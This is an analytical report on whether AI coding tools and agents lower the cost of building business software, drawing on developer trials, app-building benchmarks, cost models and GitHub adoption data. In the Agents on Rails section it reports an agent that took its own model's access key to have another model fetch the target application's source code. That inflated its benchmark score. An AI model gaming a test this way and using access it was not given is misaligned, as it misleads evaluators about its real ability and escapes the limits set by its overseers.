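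People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers who wrote the toy web server thought Copilot made them 35 per cent more productive, well below the measured effect. So it isn't safe to correct people's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

*Dear Diary*, as summarised in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), included a randomised trial with 51 developers who were new to Copilot. Activity records showed no statistically significant change, although many of the estimated effects were medium or large. In the accompanying surveys and diaries, 84 per cent of participants reported positive changes in their daily work, but the measured effects were too uncertain to confirm this.

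### METR's second trial

METR (2026) started a similar trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become more common. It covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the original trial, and their tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers' tasks took 4 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

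The 4 per cent looks especially low because the new group's projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more. But METR doesn't trust either figure and thinks the true savings are probably larger, for several reasons:

- Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing cheaper.
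- Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin ruled out AI. One developer finished none of these tasks.
- Some ran agents in the background while working on something else, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The tasks that developers hold back can distort the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and each would take five hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 13.5 of 50 hours, or 27 per cent. If the developer submits only the first six, because doing the other four by hand would be miserable, the trial will measure a saving of 5 per cent. Fair coin flips don't correct this, because they cover only the tasks that the developer submits.

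One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Unfinished tasks can have a similar effect if people abandon the hardest ones when working without AI, because the recorded times for the remaining tasks without AI are then too short. Running several agents at once makes AI look slower if developers count an hour of waiting as an hour of work, even though they spent most of it on another task.

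METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion. It also describes its data as only very weak evidence about how much the benefit has grown. METR is changing the design, with options including shorter, more intensive experiments. Selection will probably get worse as AI improves, because more people will refuse to work without it.

### Did some tasks gain more than others?

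The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut task time by about 6 per cent across the whole sample. It saved 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted beforehand that it would save at least an hour, compared with 5 per cent on the rest. Developers therefore had some idea of where AI would help, but the gain was modest even on those tasks.

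This split is by expected saving, not kind of work, so it doesn't show whether forms and database screens gained more than other tasks. TFD tried different cut-offs, chose one that gave a large gap, and gives no confidence intervals.

TFD estimated that the developer who gained the most from AI saved 25 per cent of their time. It also made a rough correction for selection, assuming that half of the possible tasks and developers are missing and that AI would have helped them more. This gives a saving of about 20 per cent, which is deliberately high because half of it depends on the estimate for that one developer. But even 20 per cent could be far too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that would take 2 hours instead of 20, and reanalysis can't recover tasks that nobody submitted.

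### Extending a recipe website

The study by Borg and colleagues comes closest to routine business software. Participants acted as consultants to a fictional company that had paid for a recipe-finding web application and received one that worked but was badly written. It had about 2,000 lines of Java, a web page, a database and a few automated tests, and it used Spring Boot, a standard framework for such systems. Participants worked remotely between October 2024 and January 2025, and 151 finished, nearly all of them professional developers.

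The study had a building phase and a maintenance phase. The researchers randomly assigned the code that people maintained, but not who used AI to build it. In the building phase, participants had to let users filter recipes by total preparation time, fix a bug that the researchers had planted, and pass three acceptance tests. People who preferred working with AI used it, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the others worked without it.

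The 39 solutions written with AI took a median of 30.7 per cent less time than the 37 written without it. For people who strongly agreed that they were habitual AI users, the estimated time saving was 55.9 per cent in the paper's abstract and about 60 per cent in the main text. Participants chose whether to use AI, so the effect of AI can't be separated from differences between those who chose it and those who didn't. The AI group had slightly more Java beginners, which might make the saving look smaller than it was. But people who already work well with AI are more likely to choose it, so the figures may not apply to everyone else.

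In the maintenance phase, the researchers randomly gave 75 new participants a solution written either with or without AI. The participants had to add another filter, for the cost per serving, without using AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code should have been slower if it was harder to understand, but their median time was 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Test coverage and code quality scores were almost the same in both groups.

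The researchers wanted 128 people for this phase but had 75, enough to reliably detect only a large effect. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and many of the times are participants' own estimates. The result is consistent with the purchase-tool example's assumption of equal maintenance costs, but also with AI-assisted code taking about a fifth longer to change.

The amount of code some AI users added may be a warning sign. Four of them each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,000, although most of them were comments, tests and a styling library. The code scored well for quality, but the next developer still has to understand a much larger system. A single afternoon's task won't show how this affects costs over several years.

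The participants' comments suggest what else takes time. They mentioned trouble setting up their computers for the project 25 times, and only one of these comments came from someone using AI. Several experienced developers who were new to Java or had forgotten it said that AI helped them get started. One participant who worked without AI said that a real client would have had to discuss how far to take the improvements. Such discussions are part of specifying software, which the study left out.

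The recipe site is the kind of small database application that businesses use, and the acceptance tests make the result comparable with the cost per accepted application. But it lacks the harder parts of a purchase tool, such as approvals and different permissions for different users, and adding a filter only involves reading records. The developers were also changing existing code, and the researchers collected the data before coding agents became common.

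### Agents, new applications and amateur builders

The tasks in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) are even closer to routine business software. In March 2026, experienced web developers used coding agents on an unfamiliar application for recording golf rounds and competitions. One task was to build a screen for setting up a tournament. The screen had to check that the tournament's short name was unique, fill in the host's details, let the user search for people to make administrators, accept file uploads and save everything. A similar screen for purchasing would make up much of the coffee-machine app. But the study was a small demonstration of a method for analysing how developers work with agents, not a measure of how much time agents save.

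None of the trials described here had people build a complete business application from scratch, and none tested people like a finance manager who makes a tool in an app builder. A trial of such people would have to compare their tools with a spreadsheet or a programmer's version, because someone who can't program has no "without AI" completion time to measure.

### From time saved to cost saved

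Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a typical study used only five. They conclude that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support simple claims that hold in every context. The few studies covered here also measure different things.

| Study | Tool | Result with AI | How close to a routine business application |
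|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | 56% less time | Partly: small, standard web code, but no database or users |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | 26% more pull requests | Unknown: whatever the developers were working on |
| Paradis and colleagues | Autocomplete and code requests | 21% less time, not clearly different from zero | Partly: a back-end service, but on Google's own systems |
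| Becker and colleagues | Chat and early agents | 19% more time | Far: very large, mature projects |
| METR, returning developers | Agents and other tools | 18% less time, not clearly different from zero | Far: mostly the same kind of work |
| METR, new developers | Agents and other tools | 4% less time, not clearly different from zero | Fairly far: some smaller and newer projects |
| Borg and colleagues, building | Autocomplete and chat | 31% less time, but people chose whether to use AI | Close: a small web application with a database |
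| Borg and colleagues, maintenance | None in this phase | No clear difference | Close: the same application |

Most of these studies measure time, and none measures the cost per accepted application. In the set tasks, the measured time covers writing code, testing it and fixing it until the tests pass. In the purchase-tool example with a framework, building and repairing take 70 of the 100 hours. A 56 per cent cut in those hours would reduce the total by 39 per cent. The 31 per cent cut from the recipe site would reduce the total by about 21 per cent, and Google's 21 per cent cut would reduce it by about 15 per cent. These figures leave out AI charges and any extra review.

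To halve the total, AI would have to cut building and repairing time by about 71 per cent. None of the trials found an average saving that large. But the METR participant who avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without would, by that estimate, have saved 90 per cent of the time on them, and the trial did not include those tasks.

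## Applications built by AI agents alone, priced against human work

Since late 2025, several tests have had AI agents build whole applications from scratch, using only a written description and no further human help. The randomised trials did not cover this task. The AI charges are usually less than the cost of half an hour of a programmer's time. It is harder to estimate how much work is left when the agent stops, and what a programmer would have charged for the same result.

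### How Vibe Code Bench works

Tran and colleagues built Vibe Code Bench around 100 web applications, 31 of which are internal business tools. Most of the team work at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. The test has four steps:

1. Language models suggest ideas for applications, drawing on consulting case studies, freelance jobs and start-up plans. Product managers and software engineers review each one. The result is a description of less than a page, in language that a non-programmer might use.
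2. An AI agent gets the description and an isolated computer on which it can run commands, edit files and open a browser. A database with a login system, a payment service in test mode and a dummy email server are ready for it to use. It has up to five hours.
3. A second AI system opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would, for example by signing up, creating a record and submitting a form. It notes whether each step worked.
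4. The application's score is the share of tests it passes, and the model's score is the average across 50 applications that Vals AI holds back for the purpose.

The full set has 964 tests with 10,131 steps, so a typical application faces about ten tests of about ten steps each.

Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, explains some of these choices. The descriptions had to be clear enough that developers working independently could each build an application that passed every test. The five-hour limit was based on how long models needed to build reasonable applications. Some early models ran out of time while still adding features and scored zero because they had not prepared the application to run, so agents now get a warning when 30 minutes remain.

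These conditions are favourable because someone has already decided what the application should do and supplied access keys for the outside services. A firm that wants a purchase tool would have to do both itself.

### Scores and charges

In March 2026, the best of the 16 models in the test scored 61.8 per cent and cost an average of $11.91 in AI charges per application. The conference summary of the paper by Tran and colleagues gives the best score as 58 per cent, which may come from an earlier round. By 3 December 2026, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* listed 53 models, and the best scored 83.5 per cent. The table shows six of them.

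| Model | Score | AI charge per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 | 61 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (newer version) | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 64.0% | $0.05 | 3 minutes |

The March and December scores are not directly comparable, because Vals AI changed the grading on 23 November. Before the change, an application passed a test if 90 per cent of the steps worked, but now every step has to work. A second model also reviews each failed step against screenshots and other records, and the failure counts only if the evidence supports it. Vals AI regraded the applications the models had already built, and all the scores fell.

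The new rules are therefore stricter, so the real improvement since March is probably larger than the 22 points between the two best scores. The improvement is clearest among the cheap models. Muse Ember costs five cents and scores slightly above March's best model, even under stricter grading. DeepSeek's model scores well above March's best at about a twentieth of the price.

The ranking among the top models is less informative. In March, the standard errors for several models were about 3 points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two models in December could easily be due to chance.

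The price difference between the models is also small compared with the cost of a person's time. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $18.90 more per application than GPT-6.2 Sol, which is about 15 minutes of work at $75 an hour. If its 4-point lead is real and saves more than 15 minutes of repairs per application, Claude Fable 5.2 is cheaper overall.

### Tests passed and applications finished

A score of 83.5 per cent can include partial credit for unfinished applications, so it isn't the share of applications the model finished. One model could score 80 per cent by building eight perfect applications out of ten and two that don't run at all, while another could do so by getting all ten 80 per cent right and finishing none. A buyer would much rather have the first model, because the cost per accepted application depends on how many pass the whole test.

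The March results were between these extremes. Among the applications built by the five best models, 8.8 per cent passed every test and 12.8 per cent passed none. The top model's most common results were near the bottom and the top of the scale. Stronger models did better than weaker ones mostly because fewer of their applications failed completely.

Vals AI gives no comparable figure in its December results, although it notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. The share of perfect applications can't be higher than the average score of 83.5 per cent. If each application had ten tests, and each test had an independent 83.5 per cent chance of passing, the share would be 0.835^10, or about 16 per cent. Failures tend to bunch together in the same applications, so the true share is probably higher, but it could be anywhere up to 83.5 per cent.

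The table does not show the cost per accepted application, because $22.13 is the average charge for an attempt. A firm could accept the results of some attempts the same day, but others need a lot of work.

### Where the applications fail

Business tools were the hardest category in March. The best model passed 77 per cent of the tests on applications for individuals, 61 per cent on those for people running a business alone, and 52 per cent on business tools. The averages for all 16 models were 43, 30 and 19 per cent. The best model also did worse on applications that relied on outside services, scoring 71 per cent on those that needed neither email nor payments and 30 per cent on the seven that needed both.

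So an average score probably overstates how well an agent builds purchase-approval software. The gap may well have narrowed since, but the December figures don't separate the categories. Claude Fable 5.2 must have passed at least 52 per cent of the tests on the 17 business tools, even if it passed every test on the other 33 applications.

Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed tests by cause in applications that did start. In 47 per cent of the failures, the model had left out a feature the description asked for. Another 20 per cent involved signing up, logging in or getting the right role. In 15 per cent, the application blocked something it should have allowed, usually because database permissions were set incorrectly. Only 2 per cent involved wrong data or faulty logic on the server.

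Missing features are easy to notice, since a finance manager who can't find the "approve" button will complain on the first day. The permission problems are more troublesome, because much of what a routine business application does is control who can see and change which records. These tests also mostly catch cases where people are wrongly denied access. An employee who can see everyone's orders may never notice the error, which is partly why the security of generated applications is a separate question.

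Across the 16 models, those that checked their work more often by opening the application in a browser tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match). The number of edits a model made had almost no relationship with its score. Better models may test more, so this doesn't prove that testing raises scores, but it fits the earlier point that agents save more when they take over steps beyond writing code.

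### App builders and later changes

Vibe Code Bench tests models inside one standard agent program. A finance manager would more likely use a product such as Lovable or Replit, and AfterQuery's *App-Bench* tested some of these in December 2025. It gave ten tools the same six app descriptions, including a hospital dashboard, a pharmacy system and a financial dashboard. Two experienced developers tried every app the tools produced and settled their disagreements together.

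The best tool, an app builder called Orchids, delivered 76.8 per cent of the required features. Anthropic's Claude Code delivered 67.5 per cent, Replit 35.1 per cent and Lovable 25.8 per cent. These figures overstate typical performance, because each tool had three attempts at each application and only the best counted. In practice, someone would have to test all three to find the best. AfterQuery's staff also supplied the access keys and put the applications online.

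User roles were again a common problem. Applications averaged 27.6 per cent on the hospital dashboard, where different kinds of staff need different screens, and 65.4 per cent on the financial dashboard. Some had no way to choose a role when signing up, so they treated every user the same. One switched between two home pages every half second, whatever role the user had.

This evidence is a year old, and the tools have surely improved since. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models improved a great deal on Vibe Code Bench over the same months. But in March a different team, using human graders, also found that logins and simple record-keeping worked reliably, while applications had trouble wherever they involved user roles or outside services.

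Users also ask for changes after seeing a first version. *FlowCheck* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four small applications, then add a feature, reorganise the code and change an existing feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected beforehand and checked each version by hand. They found 23 different failures across the twelve applications, about two each, and every system and every application had at least one. A test that stops at the first version leaves out the work of repairing such failures.

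### Agreement between graders

Replacing human testers with an AI system saves money, but the system may judge incorrectly. To check this, Tran and colleagues had people and four AI models grade the same 1,401 steps across 18 applications. Three people did the human grading, two for each application.

The human graders agreed with each other on 89 to 94 per cent of steps. Three of the four model graders agreed with the humans on 85 to 86 per cent, but the fourth, GPT-5.2, agreed on only 36 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. Using GPT-5.2 as the benchmark's grader would have given very different scores.

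Human testers also make mistakes. Krishnan reports that the automated tester was sometimes more persistent than people in looking for a feature, and correctly marked as working a step that a person had marked as broken. The old 90 per cent bar reflected how often human testers agreed with each other.

Because a test passes only if every step works, the grader's mistakes matter more. If the grader wrongly failed one step in ten at random, a working application would pass a ten-step test only 35 per cent of the time. Some models score above 80 per cent, so the actual grader must be much more accurate. The second model that reviews failures probably helps.

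Automated grading has also become cheap. Krishnan put it at $10 to $20 an application in November 2025, which was often more than the application cost to build, and Vals AI now puts it at about $2. A firm with a good list of tests could run them on every new version at little cost. People still have to write the tests, and Vals AI had professional engineers verify each one three times.

### A check from Ruby on Rails

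Ruby on Rails, the framework that generates fifteen files from one command, is a useful comparison because developers use it to build routine business software. The Rails project's own *Rails is built for AI* argues that the framework suits AI because its standard names and folders help an agent find its way, and because decades of public Rails code have given models plenty to learn from.

The Rails Foundation wanted more than anecdotal evidence, so it paid the consultancy Evil Martians to build a benchmark, according to the foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026). The foundation exists to promote Rails, so it has an interest in good results, but some of the results were unflattering.

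In its first stage, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested eight models on 21 small tasks, such as fixing a bug or closing a security hole, in Writebook, an application for publishing books online. Each model tried each task three times, and all the attempts cost $491 in total. Claude Opus 5 solved 92 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73 per cent, and its 63 attempts cost 91 cents in total. Every model solved six of the tasks every time. With so few tasks, the scores could be off by about 5 points either way, as Ruby on Rails (2026) acknowledges.

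Each task depended on a feature that Rails already has, but the models usually wrote their own version. The model that used the built-in feature most often did so in 35 per cent of attempts, and the one that used it least did so in 8 per cent. The home-made versions mostly worked, but they leave the team with extra code to maintain, and testing whether features work doesn't measure that cost.

The second stage was much harder. It had 20 requests for new features in Fizzy, an application for tracking tasks, again with three attempts each. In Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, GPT-6 Astra solved 35 per cent at its normal setting and 53 per cent at the setting that makes it reason longest. The second run cost $398 for 60 attempts, or $6.63 each. Dividing the cost by the number of successes gives a price per solved request:

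| Model, at its highest setting | Requests solved, out of 60 attempts | Total AI charge | Charge per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | $398 | $12.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 | $1,146 | $60.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | $29 | $1.81 |

All of these are cheap compared with a programmer, but someone has to check which attempts succeeded. With Luna, that means checking nearly four attempts for every one that works. If each check takes half an hour at $75 an hour, checking costs about $140 per success, and the AI charge is small by comparison. With GPT-6 Astra, checking costs about $70 per success because more of its attempts work.

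Someone also needs to read the records, as one result shows. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash seemed to solve 37 per cent at its highest setting, which would have put it second. Kryukov and colleagues then found that in 22 of its 60 attempts it had taken the access key for its own model and used it to have another model search the web for Fizzy's source code. After they put the key out of reach, it solved 17 per cent.

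A third stage, from October 2026, comes closer to building and running an application. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) explains that each task is now a series of steps, each a new session that starts from whatever the agent left behind, so the agent has to build on its own earlier work, as a firm's programmers would. Some tasks start with no existing code. Nobody knows in advance what the screens will look like, so the tests check the application from the outside, through a browser or web requests, much as in Vibe Code Bench.

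Claude Fable 5.1 scored 78.7 per cent on Vibe Code Bench and 32 per cent on the Fizzy requests. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses ten tasks from private company code, such as getting billing or taxes right, it came first and resolved 38.8 per cent. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since Vibe Code Bench gives credit for part of an application and the other two tests require a complete solution. But the results are also consistent with agents finding it harder to change an existing system than to start afresh, as METR's first trial suggested for people working with AI.

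### Looking for a human baseline

Vals AI has not published scores or hours for human developers building the Vibe Code Bench applications, though people reviewed the descriptions, verified the tests and graded some of the applications. Krishnan thought a five-hour limit would make it possible to compare people with models, since it means the same thing for both. A trial with even twenty of the applications and a few professional developers would be very informative. Without one, the price of human work has to be estimated from other sources.

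Two tests from 2025 used jobs with real prices. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. They ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26 per cent of the programming jobs in the public part of the test. Many of the jobs came from Expensify, which makes expense-claim software. Their subject matter is close to a purchase tool, but they were changes to a large existing application.

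The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, each with the price the client paid and the work a professional delivered. The best agent in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Most of the projects were in areas like design, video and architectural drawing, so the low score is weak evidence about database applications.

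Both results predate every model in the December table, and agents would probably do much better on the same jobs today. Client payments are still a useful benchmark because they cover the time a freelancer spends asking questions and fixing mistakes, which programmers' estimates of coding hours tend to leave out. They also include the freelancer's profit, so they measure the price to the buyer rather than the cost of producing the software.

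### Function points

Function points, the size measure mentioned earlier, can help estimate what the purchase tool would cost if people built it. Allan Albrecht developed them at IBM in the 1970s. The method counts five kinds of item and gives each item points according to its complexity. The standard weights for simple items are 3 for data that users enter, 4 for reports and messages that come out, 3 for plain look-ups, 7 for sets of records that the application keeps, and 5 for sets of records that it reads from other systems.

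The coffee-machine tool might count like this:

| Kind of item | Items in the tool | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Submit, decide on and delete an order; add, change and remove a machine | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| Outputs | Email to the manager; email with the result | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Look-ups | Browse machines; compare machines; view orders | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Records it keeps | Orders; machines | 2 × 7 = 14 |
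| Records from elsewhere | Staff directory, for finding the manager | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Total | | 54 |

Another person could easily get 45 or 65, for example by treating the emails as look-ups or adding a screen for administrators. The count is the same whether a programmer or an agent writes the code, and it doesn't rise when an agent writes 10,000 lines where 1,000 would do.

Turning points into a price takes two more numbers, the hours per point and the hourly rate:

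price = function points × hours per point × hourly rate

If the tool takes 80 hours to build, that is about 1.5 hours per point, or $111 a point at $75 an hour. Industry averages are usually several times higher, partly because they come from bigger projects and often include meetings, design and testing by other people. At 5 hours per point, the tool would take 270 hours and cost $20,250.

The cost of having people build a small application can vary by a factor of three or more, depending on who builds it and which hours are counted. Using a high industry average for the human side and a solo developer's hours for the AI side will therefore show a large saving that has nothing to do with AI.

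### A worked cost per application

Suppose a programmer builds an application in 80 hours at $75 an hour, for a total of $6,000. If an agent builds it instead for $22 in AI charges and leaves 16 hours of checking and repair at the same hourly rate, the application costs 16 × $75 + $22 = $1,222, about 80 per cent less.

Working out what the application should do and getting it into use take another 40 hours, with or without the agent. The total is then $9,000 without the agent and $4,222 with it, a saving of 53 per cent, which only just counts as substantially cheaper.

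The hours and the rate are assumptions, but they don't matter equally. The rate almost cancels out. At $150 an hour, the total still falls by 53 per cent, because the AI charge is tiny either way. The 16 hours matter a great deal:

| Hours of checking and repair | Building cost falls by | Total cost falls by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 60% |
| 16 | 80% | 53% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 33% |
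| 60 | 25% | 16% |

With B hours of building, F hours of other work and an AI charge worth a hours, the agent halves the total only if the checking and repair take no more than

(B − F)/2 − a

Here that is (80 − 40)/2 − 0.3, or 19.7 hours.

The benchmark scores allow a rough estimate to replace the guess of 16 hours. Suppose the features that fail the tests take a programmer as long to build as they would have without AI. GPT-6.2 Sol fails 20.5 per cent of tests, which leaves 16.4 of the 80 hours, almost exactly the assumed figure. Claude Fable 5.2 leaves 13.2 hours and saves 55 per cent of the total. March's best model failed 48 per cent of the tests on business tools, which leaves 38 hours and a saving of about 35 per cent. On this estimate, the saving from using agents rose from about 35 per cent to roughly half within nine months, although part of the difference is that the December scores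 cover all kinds of application, not just business tools.

This method leaves out the time spent on checking. At a minute per step, a person can go through a ready-made list of about a hundred steps in less than two hours, and the automated version costs $2. Reading the code for problems that the tests can't reveal takes longer. The missing features are also probably the hard ones, such as roles and payments, which would have taken more than their share of the 80 hours.

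The programmer can lower the cost by sending the agent back with a list of faults instead of fixing everything by hand. A firm can also pay for several attempts and keep the best one. In March, when three models each built the same six applications five times, most of the variation in the scores came from the building rather than the grading, so a second attempt can turn out quite different. Three attempts with Claude Fable 5.2, including automated grading, cost about $72, which is less than an hour of the programmer's time costs. Choosing the best attempt this way only works if the firm already has the tests.

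The agent saves less when compared with a framework, as was the case for the purchase tool. If Rails or Django had already cut building time to 50 hours, and the agent still left 16 hours of work, the building cost would fall by 67 per cent and the total cost by 37 per cent.

Some of the software that businesses pay for is much bigger than a one-page test application. Evil Martians' *2 martians greenfield to mvp in 4 weeks agentic coding on rails* describes how a designer and an engineer, using AI agents throughout, built a first version of one such product in four weeks. It had logins, onboarding, payments to teachers and live video. At 40 hours a week each, the work took 320 hours, which would cost $24,000 at $75 an hour. Nearly all of the cost was people's time, even though agents did much of the coding. The consultancy has an interest in making the work look quick, and there is no version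 built without AI to compare it with.

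## Records of what developers and firms produce

Benchmarks show what an agent can build alone from a short description, but programmers mostly change code that other people wrote, wait for colleagues to check their changes, and ship only some of what they write. Code-sharing sites and firms' project trackers record much of this work as it happens, and economists have used the records to compare developers and firms before and after they adopted AI. Developers clearly produce more code after adopting it, sometimes far more, but the gains in finished software are much smaller. Nobody records what a finished application cost, so any saving has to be inferred.

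### Before and after, with a comparison group

Jellyfish sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams. Its *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* sorts more than 700 firms into four groups by the share of engineers who regularly use AI, and compares how many projects each group shipped per 100 engineers. The comparison is weak because firms with more regular AI users may have shipped more before they had any AI.

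Difference-in-differences deals with part of the problem. Suppose developers who adopt an agent go from 10 pull requests a month to 16, while similar developers without one go from 10 to 12. The adopters gained 6 but would probably have gained 2 anyway, so the agent's estimated effect is 4, or 40 per cent of the old level. Lasting differences between the groups don't affect the estimate, because the method compares each group only with its own past. When people adopt at different times, researchers call the design staggered, and those who have not adopted yet can serve as the comparison. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) took this approach with open-source projects, dating adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent.

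The estimate is causal only if, without the tool, the adopters' output would have moved in parallel with the comparison group's. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' output moved together before adoption. Even if it did, people often install a new tool just as they start a big project, and that burst of work would look like an effect of the tool. If people in the comparison group also use AI without the researchers knowing, the estimate will be too small.

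### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot users. They dated the start of autocomplete use by when a developer subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For Claude Code, they used the developer's first saved change to CLAUDE.md, a settings file the tool reads. They identified the use of agents that work alone by the agents' names on the pull requests they created.

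The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Going back a year avoids comparing adopters with people who were using the same tools undetected. Other changes on GitHub between the two years could affect the estimate, though the two groups followed very similar trends in the weeks before adoption.

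The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the initial experimenting had died down. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and projects are the separate GitHub repositories (project folders) a developer worked on.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agent working with a developer | Agent working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
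| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Cumulative gains in commits are about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with the addition of agents that work with a developer, and 180 per cent with the further addition of agents that work alone. The gains are smaller for projects, at about 50 per cent, and for releases, at about 30 per cent. These totals add up effects on different people at different times, so no group of developers went through all three stages and ended up with 180 per cent more commits. The autocomplete users of 2022 averaged about 18 commits a week before adopting the tool, three times as many as the agent users of 2025.

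Developers may adopt tools when they are already busy, which would inflate the measured gains. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription seemed to raise commits by 14 per cent after 21 to 30 weeks, which they treat as no lasting effect. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, raised them by 23 per cent. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23 per cent may overstate the bias. Subtracting it still leaves a large gain from the 109 per cent measured for agents, but little of the 36 per cent for autocomplete.

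### Whose output rose

The percentages are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but together they make only about 11 per cent more commits.

The gains were largest among developers who had been making the fewest commits. Agents working with a developer raised commits by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of users, who had averaged less than one commit every two weeks, and by 62 per cent in the most active quarter, who had averaged about 20 a week. Adding autocomplete and agents that work alone brings the total increase for the most active developers to about 90 per cent, half the headline figure. This is probably a better guide to the gains among people a firm would pay to write software.

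Commits rose by 199 per cent among Claude Code users, 94 per cent among Codex users and 43 per cent among users of Copilot's agent. Releases rose by 29 per cent with Claude Code and barely changed with the other two. Claude Code's early users may have been unusually skilled, and the method can't separate a tool's effect from differences between the people who chose each tool.

The release figures leave out most of the sample. A percentage change needs a starting level above zero, so they cover only developers who had put out at least one release in the weeks before adopting, which was 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users. They exclude anyone who shipped a program for the first time because an agent made it possible, although such people are the most likely to build small tools that nobody would have built before.

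### How the elasticity of 0.25 is fitted

The weak-link model described earlier depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and later work such as review. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. Agents also help with later steps, so an increase in pull requests could come from more code or from the agent's help with the pull request itself.

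They started from the 228 per cent gain in lines of code and used the model to predict the gain in files, then used that prediction to get the gain in commits, and so on up to releases. Two numbers control how fast the gain shrinks: the weight of the earlier output, θ, and the elasticity, σ. They assumed that both are the same at every step and chose the pair that brought the five predictions closest to the measurements, which was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Working through the formula with these values gives:

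| Measure | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The elasticity is low because most of the gain disappears at the first step, from lines to files, and the later losses are smaller. With an elasticity of 1, each step would keep the same fraction of the gain (measured in logarithms).

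The model fits well, but that is expected with two free parameters and five data points. It also relies heavily on the drop from lines to files, and a tool that wrote wordier code would produce the same drop even if no human were slowing the work. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject every autocomplete suggestion. That is true, but a busy programmer may well accept a long suggestion where a short one would do. The researchers describe the model as highly stylised and the exercise as suggestive.

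The fitted values imply that unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9.5 per cent, hardly more than the model's 9.1 per cent estimate for autocomplete. If the model is right, a tool that only writes code had already delivered nearly all it could by 2022. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice this limit, so they must also be helping with the later steps. The gains in files, commits and pull requests were also much larger than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

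### New apps and their users

If building has become cheaper, more software should reach the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four stores, leaving out those made by large platform owners such as Apple and Google. New iPhone and iPad apps numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, but recovered to about 60,000 a month by mid-2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New applications on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

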